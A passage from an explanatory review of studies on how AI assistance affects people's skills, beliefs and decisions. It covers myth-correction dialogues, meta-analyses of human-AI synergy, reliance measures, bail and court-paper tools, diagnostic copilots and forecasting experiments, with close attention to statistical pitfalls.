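|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 60 | 60 | 25 | 0 |
| 85 | 60 | 70 | 25 | −10 |
| 85 | 60 | 50 | 25 | +10 |
| 62 | 60 | 70 | 2 | −10 |

The first row shows dependence without deskilling. The next two rows have the same gap, but the AI users lost ability in one and gained it in the other. In the last row the gap is almost zero, yet the AI users are 10 points worse than they would have been. A tool can therefore do harm without making people dependent on it, and a study that measured only the gap would not detect that harm.

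Even the gap between people's accuracy with and without AI help is hard to measure fairly. Trattner describes a study of 552 American adults in which people in the two AI groups judged four health claims with the AI's help and then four more without it. In the group that saw the AI's answer first, accuracy was 88.6% with help and 69.2% without. But the unaided claims always came last, so tiredness or earlier practice may account for some of the 19-point gap. Trattner acknowledges this flaw and recommends randomizing when people get help.

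### A worked case: myths about psychology

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) reports an experiment with most of these features. In it, 375 adults rated 16 common misconceptions, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brain, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The experiment targeted each person's highest-rated misconception, which had to be rated above 50.

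They then randomly assigned people to three groups of 125. One group discussed their misconception with an AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it over three rounds and responded to each person's reasons for believing it. A second group read a textbook-style passage on the same subject. The third had a neutral chat with the AI about their healthcare system, firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. This group was a baseline for people who talk to an AI and take the same surveys but get no correction. Everyone rated the 16 statements again immediately afterwards, after 10 days and after two months.

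These are the average ratings of the targeted misconception among people who completed every survey:

| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the misconception | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Neutral AI chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

The dialogue clearly reduced belief in the misconceptions it addressed, and at first it did so more than the passage. That comparison is less demanding than it sounds. Corbett and Tangen call the passage a refutation, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the passages addressed the misconceptions only indirectly, without naming them or saying they were false. Corbett and Tangen had predicted that the dialogue would also reduce belief in other misconceptions, which nobody had discussed, but ratings of these did not differ detectably between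 the groups at any point. The study therefore found retention but no sign of transfer.

### What "persisted" means

In their abstract, Corbett and Tangen write that the AI's advantage "persisted" at 10 days but had diminished by two months, when the dialogue and textbook groups "converged". Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data using all 375 participants, including those who missed a later survey, so their figures differ slightly from the averages in the table. They estimate that the AI dialogue's advantage over the neutral chat was 36.6 points immediately afterwards, 29.6 at 10 days and 20.8 at two months, a total drop of 15.8 points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 22.6).

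It would be natural to conclude that people in the dialogue group slid back 15.8 points towards their old belief, but they didn't. An advantage is a difference between two groups, so it can shrink because either of them changes:

change in advantage = rebound in the AI group + decline in the comparison group

15.8 = 6.0 + 9.8.

Belief rebounded by only 6.0 points in the dialogue group. The other 9.8 points, or 62% of the change, came from the neutral group, whose members became less convinced of their misconceptions without any correction from the researchers.

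In the dialogue group, the average rating fell 39 points at first and was still 34 points below its starting level two months later, so about 88% of the fall remained. But only 57% of the advantage over the neutral chat remained. The 57% is a better guide to how much of the dialogue's effect lasted, because some people in the dialogue group would probably have become less convinced anyway. A claim that an effect persisted should therefore include the comparison group and the length of the follow-up.

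The claim about convergence is weaker. The dialogue's advantage over the textbook passage was 9.8 points immediately afterwards and 8.2 at two months. Both groups had rebounded by similar amounts, so there was little sign that they were converging. Corbett and Tangen inferred convergence because the difference was no longer statistically significant at two months, which is a common mistake in this kind of research.

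### Common faults

**Comparing people only with their earlier selves** can mislead, because scores change for many reasons. Every group in the logic-puzzle experiment got faster during the experiment. People with cheap access to the AI gained 1.32 puzzles a minute, but people without the AI gained 1.95. If anything, the AI slowed learning, though the evidence is weak, since chance alone would produce a shortfall this large almost one time in ten. This kind of comparison can also make an AI look harmful. Trattner cites a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's unaided accuracy on new claims fell, but the study had no comparison group, so the cause could have been boredom or harder claims. Giving different people the same sets of claims in a different order guards against harder claims, but not against boredom.

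When researchers select people or answers because they are extreme, the next measurement is usually less extreme, even if nothing has happened in between. This is called regression to the mean. Ratings vary somewhat from day to day, and the highest of a person's 16 ratings is likely to be one that happened to be high that day. In Corbett and Tangen's pilot study, the correlation between people's ratings of the same statement 10 days apart averaged 0.73, low enough to allow for this kind of variation. The targeted ratings also averaged about 91 out of 100, so they could fall much further than they could rise. This may explain part of the 14-point decline in the neutral group, which chatted about pets and firefighters. In a before-and-after study of that group alone, those chats would have appeared to reduce belief in psychological myths. Researchers therefore need a comparison group selected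 in the same way, because regression to the mean should then affect both groups about equally.

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. At two months, 92% of the textbook group answered Corbett and Tangen's survey, compared with 88% of the dialogue group and 80% of the neutral group. If the most convinced members of the neutral group were the ones who left, part of that group's decline would be due to their absence rather than to people changing their minds.

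Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested this by filling in the missing answers with estimates, then moving the estimates for one group at a time up or down by as much as 30 points. The AI's advantage over the neutral chat still shrank in every case, by between 9.6 and 21.6 points. It was less certain how much of that shrinkage came from the neutral group's decline. The decline's share fell from 62% to 39% if the missing neutral participants believed their misconceptions 30 points more strongly than estimated. However, that calculation allowed some impossible ratings above 100, and the share stayed above half when the researchers kept ratings within the scale.

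Researchers can also create this problem by excluding people who ignored the AI or rushed through the assisted phase, because those left in the AI group may then be more diligent than the comparison group. The main analysis should therefore include every participant, counted in the group they were randomly assigned to.

**Too few classrooms or test questions.** Students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable, so a trial that assigns whole classes to use AI has fewer independent data points than students. In a trial of AI maths tutors by Bastani and colleagues, 2,848 observations came from 44 classrooms. The original analysis allowed for this grouping, but its method can overstate the certainty of a result when there are so few classrooms. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues applied a correction for small numbers of classrooms, the probability that chance alone would produce a drop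 in exam scores as large as the one observed rose from 2% to 11%. Using too few test questions causes a similar problem. A study in which a thousand people judge the same four claims can measure precisely how well people judge those claims, but not how well they judge claims in general.

**A test that is too easy can't detect an improvement.** If nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, scores have little room to rise, which researchers call a *ceiling effect*. In Vicente and colleagues' study of medical students, those who had trained without AI made errors on only about 2% of ordinary cases, so AI training could hardly have improved on that. A test that is far too hard can miss a decline, because people who are already close to guessing have little room to get worse. Trying out the questions on a small group first helps avoid both problems.

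Corbett and Tangen were right to measure retention by asking about the same misconception again. But this can't show whether people have become better at recognising misconceptions in general, which is why participants' ratings of the other 15 statements matter. Repeated questions can also change people's answers. A person asked four times whether we use only 10% of our brain may start to wonder why, and look it up. On an immediate retest, people may instead remember the rating they gave a few minutes earlier and repeat it to be consistent.

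### No detected difference is not the same as no difference

Researchers usually call a difference *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A difference that misses this threshold may be zero, or it may be real but too small for the study to detect. Among people who completed every survey, the AI dialogue's advantage over the textbook passage barely changed, from 8.7 points straight after the session to 8.1 points at two months, but the two-month advantage was not significant after a correction for making several comparisons. With all participants included, the two-month advantage was 8.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 15.5. This is significant, though some other reasonable methods put it just short of significance.

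To show that two groups are about the same, researchers need an *equivalence test*. Before seeing the results, they should choose a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If the margin is 5 points, they run one test in each direction to see whether the data rule out a true difference of 5 points or more. They can conclude that the groups are equivalent to within 5 points only if both tests succeed.

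A simple way to do the same thing is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues applied this to the claim that the dialogue and textbook groups had converged. The AI's advantage shrank by an estimated 1.6 points between the first test and the two-month test, with a 90% interval from −4.1 to 7.2. The interval fits within margins of 10 or 7.5 points, but not 5. Fitting within the wider margins is weak evidence of stability, since a 7.5-point drop would remove about three quarters of the initial 9.8-point advantage. The researchers also chose the margins after the data were available. They conclude only that they detected no change, not that the advantage was stable.

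Showing equivalence requires a large sample. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 275 people in each group at the final test to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence to within 5 points, even if the true difference is zero. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would require about 1,100 people per group.

Many studies will therefore end without a clear answer. In Trattner's study of health claims, 474 people returned after about eight days to judge 16 new claims without the AI. Those who had practised with a version that showed evidence before the answer did slightly worse than those who had seen the answer first. Their odds of a correct judgment were about 21% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 38% lower to just above no difference, so the result narrowly missed significance. An equivalence test also failed to show that the two groups were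 within 5 percentage points of each other. Trattner's protocol classes such results as "unresolved", so that researchers don't have to report them as either an effect or the absence of one.

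## Do people decide better with AI advice?

Most experiments on AI advice measure how accurate people are when they have the advice. Whether the advice counts as helping depends on the comparison. People with AI show *augmentation* if they do better than people alone, and *synergy* if they also do better than the AI alone.

One research team's experiments show the difference between augmentation and synergy. They used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. Participants looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice. This was augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone was right 73% of the time and participants would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Participants identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, while the AI alone was again right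 73% of the time, so this task showed both augmentation and synergy.

When the law requires a judge or doctor to make the decision, the practical question is whether they decide better with AI than without it (augmentation). Whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone (synergy) matters more when the AI could do the task alone, because adding a person could make the results worse.

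### The pooled evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which discusses the hotel and bird experiments, is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI that classify or predict. The same researchers have since released *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI that AI agents update as new studies appear. Both report results as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

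| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), from 1,955 results |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 results |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The 2024 analysis drew on 370 results. The two analyses share almost no studies, yet both find augmentation on average and no synergy. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

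The two figures for 2026 describe different sets of experiments. The first comes from 420 papers. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and those may not be typical. The other experiments don't show whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done alone.

The synergy estimate is also sensitive to outliers. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments from the 54, it shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but stayed clearly negative. The benchmark is also slightly harsh. If people and the AI are equally good, the combination is still compared with whichever scored higher in that experiment, and that higher score is partly luck.

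The augmentation estimate may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. That pattern can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard check found no sign of missing studies, but it can't rule them out. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different developer found no wrong numbers in its own sample of 30.

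### Why the results vary so much

Neither average predicts what a particular tool will do. For synergy, real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for an estimated 98% of the variation in results (*I²*) in the 2024 analysis and 94% in the 2026 one.

Some of this variation depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. This skill would matter a lot, because the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied.

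Arithmetic may also contribute, because if an AI is right on 95 items out of 100, a person can correct at most five of its answers but can wrongly change 95. Synergy should therefore become harder as AI improves, even if people get no worse at using it. Augmentation should become easier, and the 2026 analysis found larger gains over people alone where the AI was better at the task than the people were.

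The 2024 synergy estimate also varied with the kind of task. It was −0.27 for decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creative tasks such as writing, although the creative estimate drew on only 34 results and its confidence interval included zero. The −0.27 estimate is the relevant one here, because checking a claim or diagnosing a patient from a list of possibilities is a decision.

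The evidence on how to improve decisions made with AI is weaker. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Their advantage over people alone was also larger when the AI explained its answers, though the 2024 analysis had found no such benefit. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons. Studies that share one feature also often share others, so an experiment that divides the work may also have a better AI or a more suitable task.

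### A more favourable estimate

Riedl and Weidmann reach a more positive conclusion in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered a few questions alone, then nine more while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

A simple comparison of scores could mislead if some people had harder questions in one phase than in the other. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used *item response theory*, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together:

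chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty)).

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If their ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The model gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and each question a separate difficulty for each condition. It can then estimate how the same person would do on the same question with and without the AI, even if they answered it in only one condition. Most people answered only three questions without the AI, which is too few to estimate an individual's ability well, so the model pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

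Measured this way, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but in the terms used above it is augmentation, because they compare people using AI with people working alone. The gain includes cases where someone simply copied a right answer from the AI. The meta-analyses also found that people do better with AI than alone.

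People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which scored 71%, even though GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people alone. On questions that the person and the AI would each probably get wrong alone, the pair scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by always using the more accurate partner's answer (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1).

This may be because people could question the AI. Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people answered questions alone or with a fixed AI recommendation and an explanation. The gains came almost entirely from people accepting the AI's right answers. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone.

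This contrast shows that the method doesn't find synergy everywhere, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems. An AI may also fail a question in a standard test but answer it correctly when a user rephrases it. Rephrasing a question to get a better answer is a useful skill, but it doesn't mean that the person could judge the answer. The leading models of late 2026 are also far stronger than both models tested, so people using them would have less to add on questions like these.

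The study also suggests that working well with AI is partly a separate skill. The estimated correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was only 0.34, but it was 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone, whose solo ability the researchers could measure more precisely. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the AI knew tended to do better with it, but not when working alone. The researchers didn't try to teach anyone this habit, so it may be a sign of some other strength.

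### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

A total score can hide a change in how people use advice. Suppose Maya judges 100 posts as true or false, and an AI is right about 80 of them.

| | Right when the AI is right (80 posts) | Right when the AI is wrong (20 posts) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya alone | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Maya with the AI's advice | 58 | 4 | 62 |
| The AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

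A study that reported only Maya's total score would find that the advice had no effect. But of the posts that the AI got wrong, she judged 40% correctly on her own and only 20% with its advice. If her job is to check the AI, she now catches half as many of its errors.

To measure the two parts of appropriate reliance, we need to know what Maya would have said without the AI's advice. Suppose she judged every post before seeing the AI's answer, then changed her judgment only when doing so made it match that answer.

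- **Following right advice she would have missed.** She was wrong and the AI was right about 26 posts. She switched on 4 of them, or 15%.
- **Rejecting wrong advice.** She was right and the AI was wrong about 8 posts. She kept her answer on 4 of them, or 50%.

How often she agreed with the AI would be much less informative. That number rose from 66 posts to 74, but she already agreed with the AI on most of those 74 before she saw its answer.

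Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that these measures judge people by hindsight. Maya and the AI disagreed about 34 posts, and the AI was right about 26 of them. If nothing in the posts indicated which 26, her best policy was to accept the AI's answer every time. She would then score 80 and catch none of the AI's errors, but it would be unfair to call that a failure of judgment.

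They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the better partner, here 80. The *rational benchmark* is the best score anyone could get by choosing between the two answers case by case. If the posts contained enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark would be 88, because Maya was right about 8 posts that the AI got wrong.

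With the advice, Maya scored 62, which is 26 points below that benchmark. Guo and colleagues divide this kind of shortfall into two parts:

- **Reliance loss** comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Maya switched to its answer on 8 posts. If all 8 switches had been right, she would have scored 70, still 18 points short of 88.
- **Discrimination loss** comes from following it in the wrong cases. Half of Maya's 8 switches were mistakes, so she scored 62 instead of 70, a loss of 8 points.

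Maya's main problem was therefore following the AI too rarely, even though the most visible harm came from following it when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues point to the same apparent contradiction in published research. People often score below the AI, which suggests they should follow it more, yet researchers find that much of the loss comes from accepting its errors.

They reanalysed three experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people answering law-school admission questions with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but still fell well short of the benchmark. Participants followed the AI slightly too often, but nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker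 would have gained little from consulting them, so the experiment was almost certain to show no synergy, however well people used the advice.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. The main calculations assume, as does the figure of 88 for Maya, that each case contains enough information for an ideal decision-maker to identify the right answer, which may not be true of real cases. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

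### Do people still catch the AI's mistakes?

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found almost the same pattern in real data as in Maya's invented scores. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, conversations in which an AI might be lying, and plans that might be unsafe for a robot to carry out. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's decision.

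One group worked alone. A second group saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, presented with reasons and in random order. A third group worked with Google's Gemini, which split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Group decisions | All items | Items the AI got wrong | Change on items the AI got right |
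|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% alone, 61.7% assisted | 36.7% alone, 20.6% assisted | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% alone, 64.5% assisted | 36.2% alone, 21.8% assisted | up 11.5 points |

Total accuracy barely changed, but the groups corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Offering alternatives didn't solve this. On the lying test, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time, although they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one. Gemini had usually filled in so many answers that people mostly reviewed its work. In 86.5% of sessions on one set of questions about different cultures, people had nothing left to fill in.

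When people judged robot plans alone, they recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. With help, they were better at recognising safe plans as safe. At least part of this pattern seems to come from people becoming more willing to call any plan safe.

These comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the change. The researchers recruited people for each condition separately and have no record of random assignment. They also defined the AI's errors by the answers it gave when tested alone, which could differ from the advice people saw. On one set of factual questions, assisted accuracy fell by 26.3 points, but the assistants couldn't search the web, and the unassisted people may have looked things up. Still, a large fall in corrected errors appeared with two models and two methods.

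The loss matters because people and AI make different mistakes. On 12.7% of all items, the unassisted group was right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. That gap overstates the achievable improvement because some of the group's correct answers were lucky guesses. On true-or-false questions, random guessing would be right on about half of the items the AI got wrong, but there would be no way to tell which items those were.

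The researchers tried to choose automatically between the person's answer and the AI's, mostly using how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and partner, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than always using whichever source was better overall. They suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, which led to more appropriate reliance in an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, or asking people for their own judgment first.

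### Bail decisions

Testing advice on real decisions is harder, because the decision can make it impossible to find out whether it was right. For example, a judge who thinks an arrested person will commit another crime can require a cash payment for release. Nobody then finds out what that person would have done if released without paying. This is called the *selective labels problem*.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that random assignment gets around it. Suppose judges see an algorithm's advice for 1,000 randomly chosen people and decide another 1,000 cases without it. These invented figures show what happens to the people released without payment:

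| | Released without payment | Stay out of trouble | Commit a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without advice | 700 | 560 | 140 |
| Judges with advice | 720 | 570 | 150 |

With advice, judges wrongly release 10 more people, but they also release 10 more people who stay out of trouble. Because of random assignment, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so judges with advice must have needlessly demanded cash from 10 fewer of them. The total number of errors is therefore the same, and the researchers can work this out without knowing how many errors were made in either group. The method requires that the advice affect people only through the judge's decision, so the arrested person shouldn't know whether the judge saw it.

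In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw recommendations in some cases from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores people on their age and criminal history. Judges agreed with the formula's recommendation in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 75.5% when they had. Their error rate didn't change detectably. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judges, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble, so following it more often would probably have made the judges' decisions worse.

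In the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI tended to succeed when people alone did better than the AI alone, but the judges here did not decide better with the scores. Seeing the scores in some cases may have changed how judges decided the others, a bias that Wang and Baiocchi warn about in trials that randomise decisions instead of people.

### Checking court papers

A different court tool gave better results. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the court can issue a *default judgment* for the company suing them, but it should first check that the company's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 default judgments in Los Angeles and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them.

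In one study, researchers built an assistant that judges whether a case meets each of seven requirements and cites the passages it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant took 25.9% less time and were right 5.3 percentage points more often, averaged over the seven requirements. Average accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant. The difference between the last two is too small to show that students improved on the assistant's accuracy, but they didn't reduce it, as people often do when the AI is more accurate than they are. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted some that students working alone avoided.

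The citations may explain this, since checking a quoted date is much easier than searching about 55 pages for it. The gains were largest on requirements that involved such searching. However, the researchers didn't test a version without citations, so they can't say how much the citations contributed.

The extra accuracy also came mainly from fewer false alarms. For the requirement that the papers support the stated amount of the debt, the published rates imply that errors fell from about 29 to 11 in 204 reviews, and that about 17 of the 18 avoided errors would have been rejections of valid papers. Students caught only about one more defect, 12 of 14 instead of 11. For the requirement that limits the judgment to what the company originally asked for, however, they caught 17 of 18 defects instead of 11.

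The balance could differ in a real court. The students tended to reject too many cases, while the court had rejected none of the 92 requests in one of the audit's random samples. Court staff also spend about four minutes on a case, but the study allowed ten.

### Simulated consultations with a doctor

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses and questions in real time. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with patients played by an AI. The researchers randomly chose which consultations included the assistant. After each consultation, the doctor listed up to three diagnoses.

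Doctors listed the correct diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. This is a gain of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The accuracy of their first choice rose from 47.8% to 57.0%, but the confidence interval for that gain included zero. The evidence is therefore stronger that the assistant helped doctors think of the correct diagnosis than that it helped them recognise it as the most likely one.

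The doctors without the assistant couldn't look anything up, so the study doesn't show that the assistant beats the references doctors normally use. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Doctors with the assistant did better than doctors without it (augmentation), but not detectably better or worse than the AI alone, so there was no evidence of synergy.

The benefit seemed concentrated in difficult cases. Accuracy rose by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 7.7 in the easiest. But the researchers defined difficulty by how often unassisted doctors had failed on each case, then used those same results as the comparison. Some cases counted as hard partly because those doctors had been unlucky. This is regression to the mean again, and it would exaggerate both the gain on hard cases and the loss on easy ones.

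The study tested for over-reliance by comparing consultations where doctors saw the assistant's suggestions with ones where it produced suggestions they couldn't see. When its main suggestion was wrong, 56.9% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it if they had seen it. Even when they hadn't, 40.4% matched, because doctors and the AI often make the same mistake independently. After adjustment, the difference was 17 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8 points. The assistant may have led doctors into some errors, but most of the matching errors would probably have happened anyway.

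## Does AI help people forecast more accurately?

Studies of AI advice often have trouble establishing the right answer, because experts can share the AI's mistakes and a judge's decision can prevent researchers from seeing what would otherwise have happened. Forecasting avoids both problems. If people make forecasts in November about events in December, researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened, and they can score a person, an AI and a person using an AI in the same way. Nobody can know the answers in advance, so an AI can't have memorised them during training. Researchers score only the forecast, not how fluent the reasoning behind it is. However, they have to wait for the outcomes, and they need many questions because luck affects each outcome.

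### An experiment with two assistants

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot improves people's forecasts. On 21 November 2023, they asked people to forecast six numbers for the end of December, including a US share index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the value of the dollar in roubles. They analysed data from 991 people, after excluding 161 who failed an attention check or didn't engage with their chatbot.

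The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, without internet access. The researchers instructed one group's model to reason like a *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. This meant starting from how often similar events had happened (the *base rate*), then adjusting for the case at hand. They instructed the other group's model to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used a much weaker model, which they instructed not to forecast.

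The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the true number. To combine errors across the six questions, they limited the influence of extreme answers, then divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question.

| Group | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
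| Superforecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, error was 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was small enough to be chance, even though the superforecasting assistant was more accurate on every question when the researchers asked each assistant for its own forecasts.

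One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power behind the currency), explains much of this puzzling result. Some people may have entered Bitcoin's price instead. The median forecast from people with the overconfident assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and closer to the truth. Without this question, error was 41% lower with the superforecasting assistant and 29% lower with the overconfident one, a statistically significant difference between the two. However, the researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the results.

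Even then, the overconfident assistant helped. Perhaps many people had little idea whether the answer was in the hundreds or the millions, and any assistant that gave a number could have put them in the right range. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the control group's model was weaker and also didn't give forecasts. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it doesn't directly show that people forecast better with GPT-4 Turbo than alone.

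### Skill and the wisdom of crowds

In other kinds of work, AI has often helped weaker performers most. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this pattern by using a short forecasting test at the start to split people into a more skilled and a less skilled half. The benefit was almost identical in both halves. But the margin of error was wide. The superforecasting assistant's benefit for skilled people could have been anywhere from less than half as large as for less skilled people to 50% larger. The test was also a poor measure of skill, since people in the upper half of the control group did not forecast detectably better than the rest of that group.

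A second concern was that AI might make a crowd less accurate even while it helped each member. The median of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual ones, because people's errors partly cancel out. If everyone takes the same number from a chatbot, the median has the same error as the chatbot.

The results for crowds were mixed. Using medians instead of averages, error across all six questions was 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.41 with the overconfident one. Without the Bitcoin question, the figures were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28, so the overconfident assistant went from best to worst. There was no consistent sign that the assistants harmed crowd accuracy, but the experiment is weak evidence about crowds in general because a single question could change the ranking this much.

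The experiment measured only how accurately people forecast with AI assistance. People could consult their chatbot throughout the six main questions, and nobody made a second set of forecasts without it.

### Three styles of use

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a smaller pilot study of how people used AI. The 78 participants, in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen had access to one of four AI models. The questions came from Polymarket, where people bet real money on future events. Ming multiplied Brier scores by 100, so someone who always says 50% scores 25.

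Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it. "Automators" mostly adopted the model's answer, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
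| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 |

The Cyborgs did better than any of the four models and almost as well as the market. The Validators did worse than someone who always says 50%. The study can't show that the Cyborgs' style of working caused their good scores, so it doesn't establish that people should learn to work like them.

Ming assigned people to work with or without AI, but their styles of using it emerged during the work. Those who became Cyborgs already scored much higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, and higher on reasoning. Among people working alone, those with the same traits tended to forecast better, so the Cyborgs might have been the best forecasters in any group. Ming also sorted people into styles afterwards, and with nine people in a style, a few unusual individuals or one strong team could shape the result.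 Ming therefore calls the comparison between styles descriptive.

These problems have less effect on the comparison between people assigned to work with AI and those assigned to work without it, which shows a much smaller difference. The average score, weighted by the number of people in each style, was about 13.6 with AI and 14.7 without it. The published figures imply a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, and more if teammates influenced one another. The pilot is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit, no benefit or some harm from access to AI.

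The Cyborgs may also have come close to the market by copying Polymarket's prices, which are public. Anyone who copied them at the right time would have scored about 3.5. Ming doesn't report whether participants could look up the prices, but plans to fix the timing of forecasts relative to the market in a larger replication.

Another 30 people used a version of the weakest model that withheld answers and asked questions to prompt their reasoning. Those whom Ming classed as would-be Automators scored 14.9, about the same as people working alone, presumably because they had no answer to copy. Nine of the 30 (30%) became Cyborgs, and they scored 4.2. The share in the main study was 21%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Users rated their satisfaction with this version at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

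Ming didn't test anyone without the AI afterwards, so the pilot can't show whether this version taught people more than one that answers.

### AI catches up with the best human forecasters

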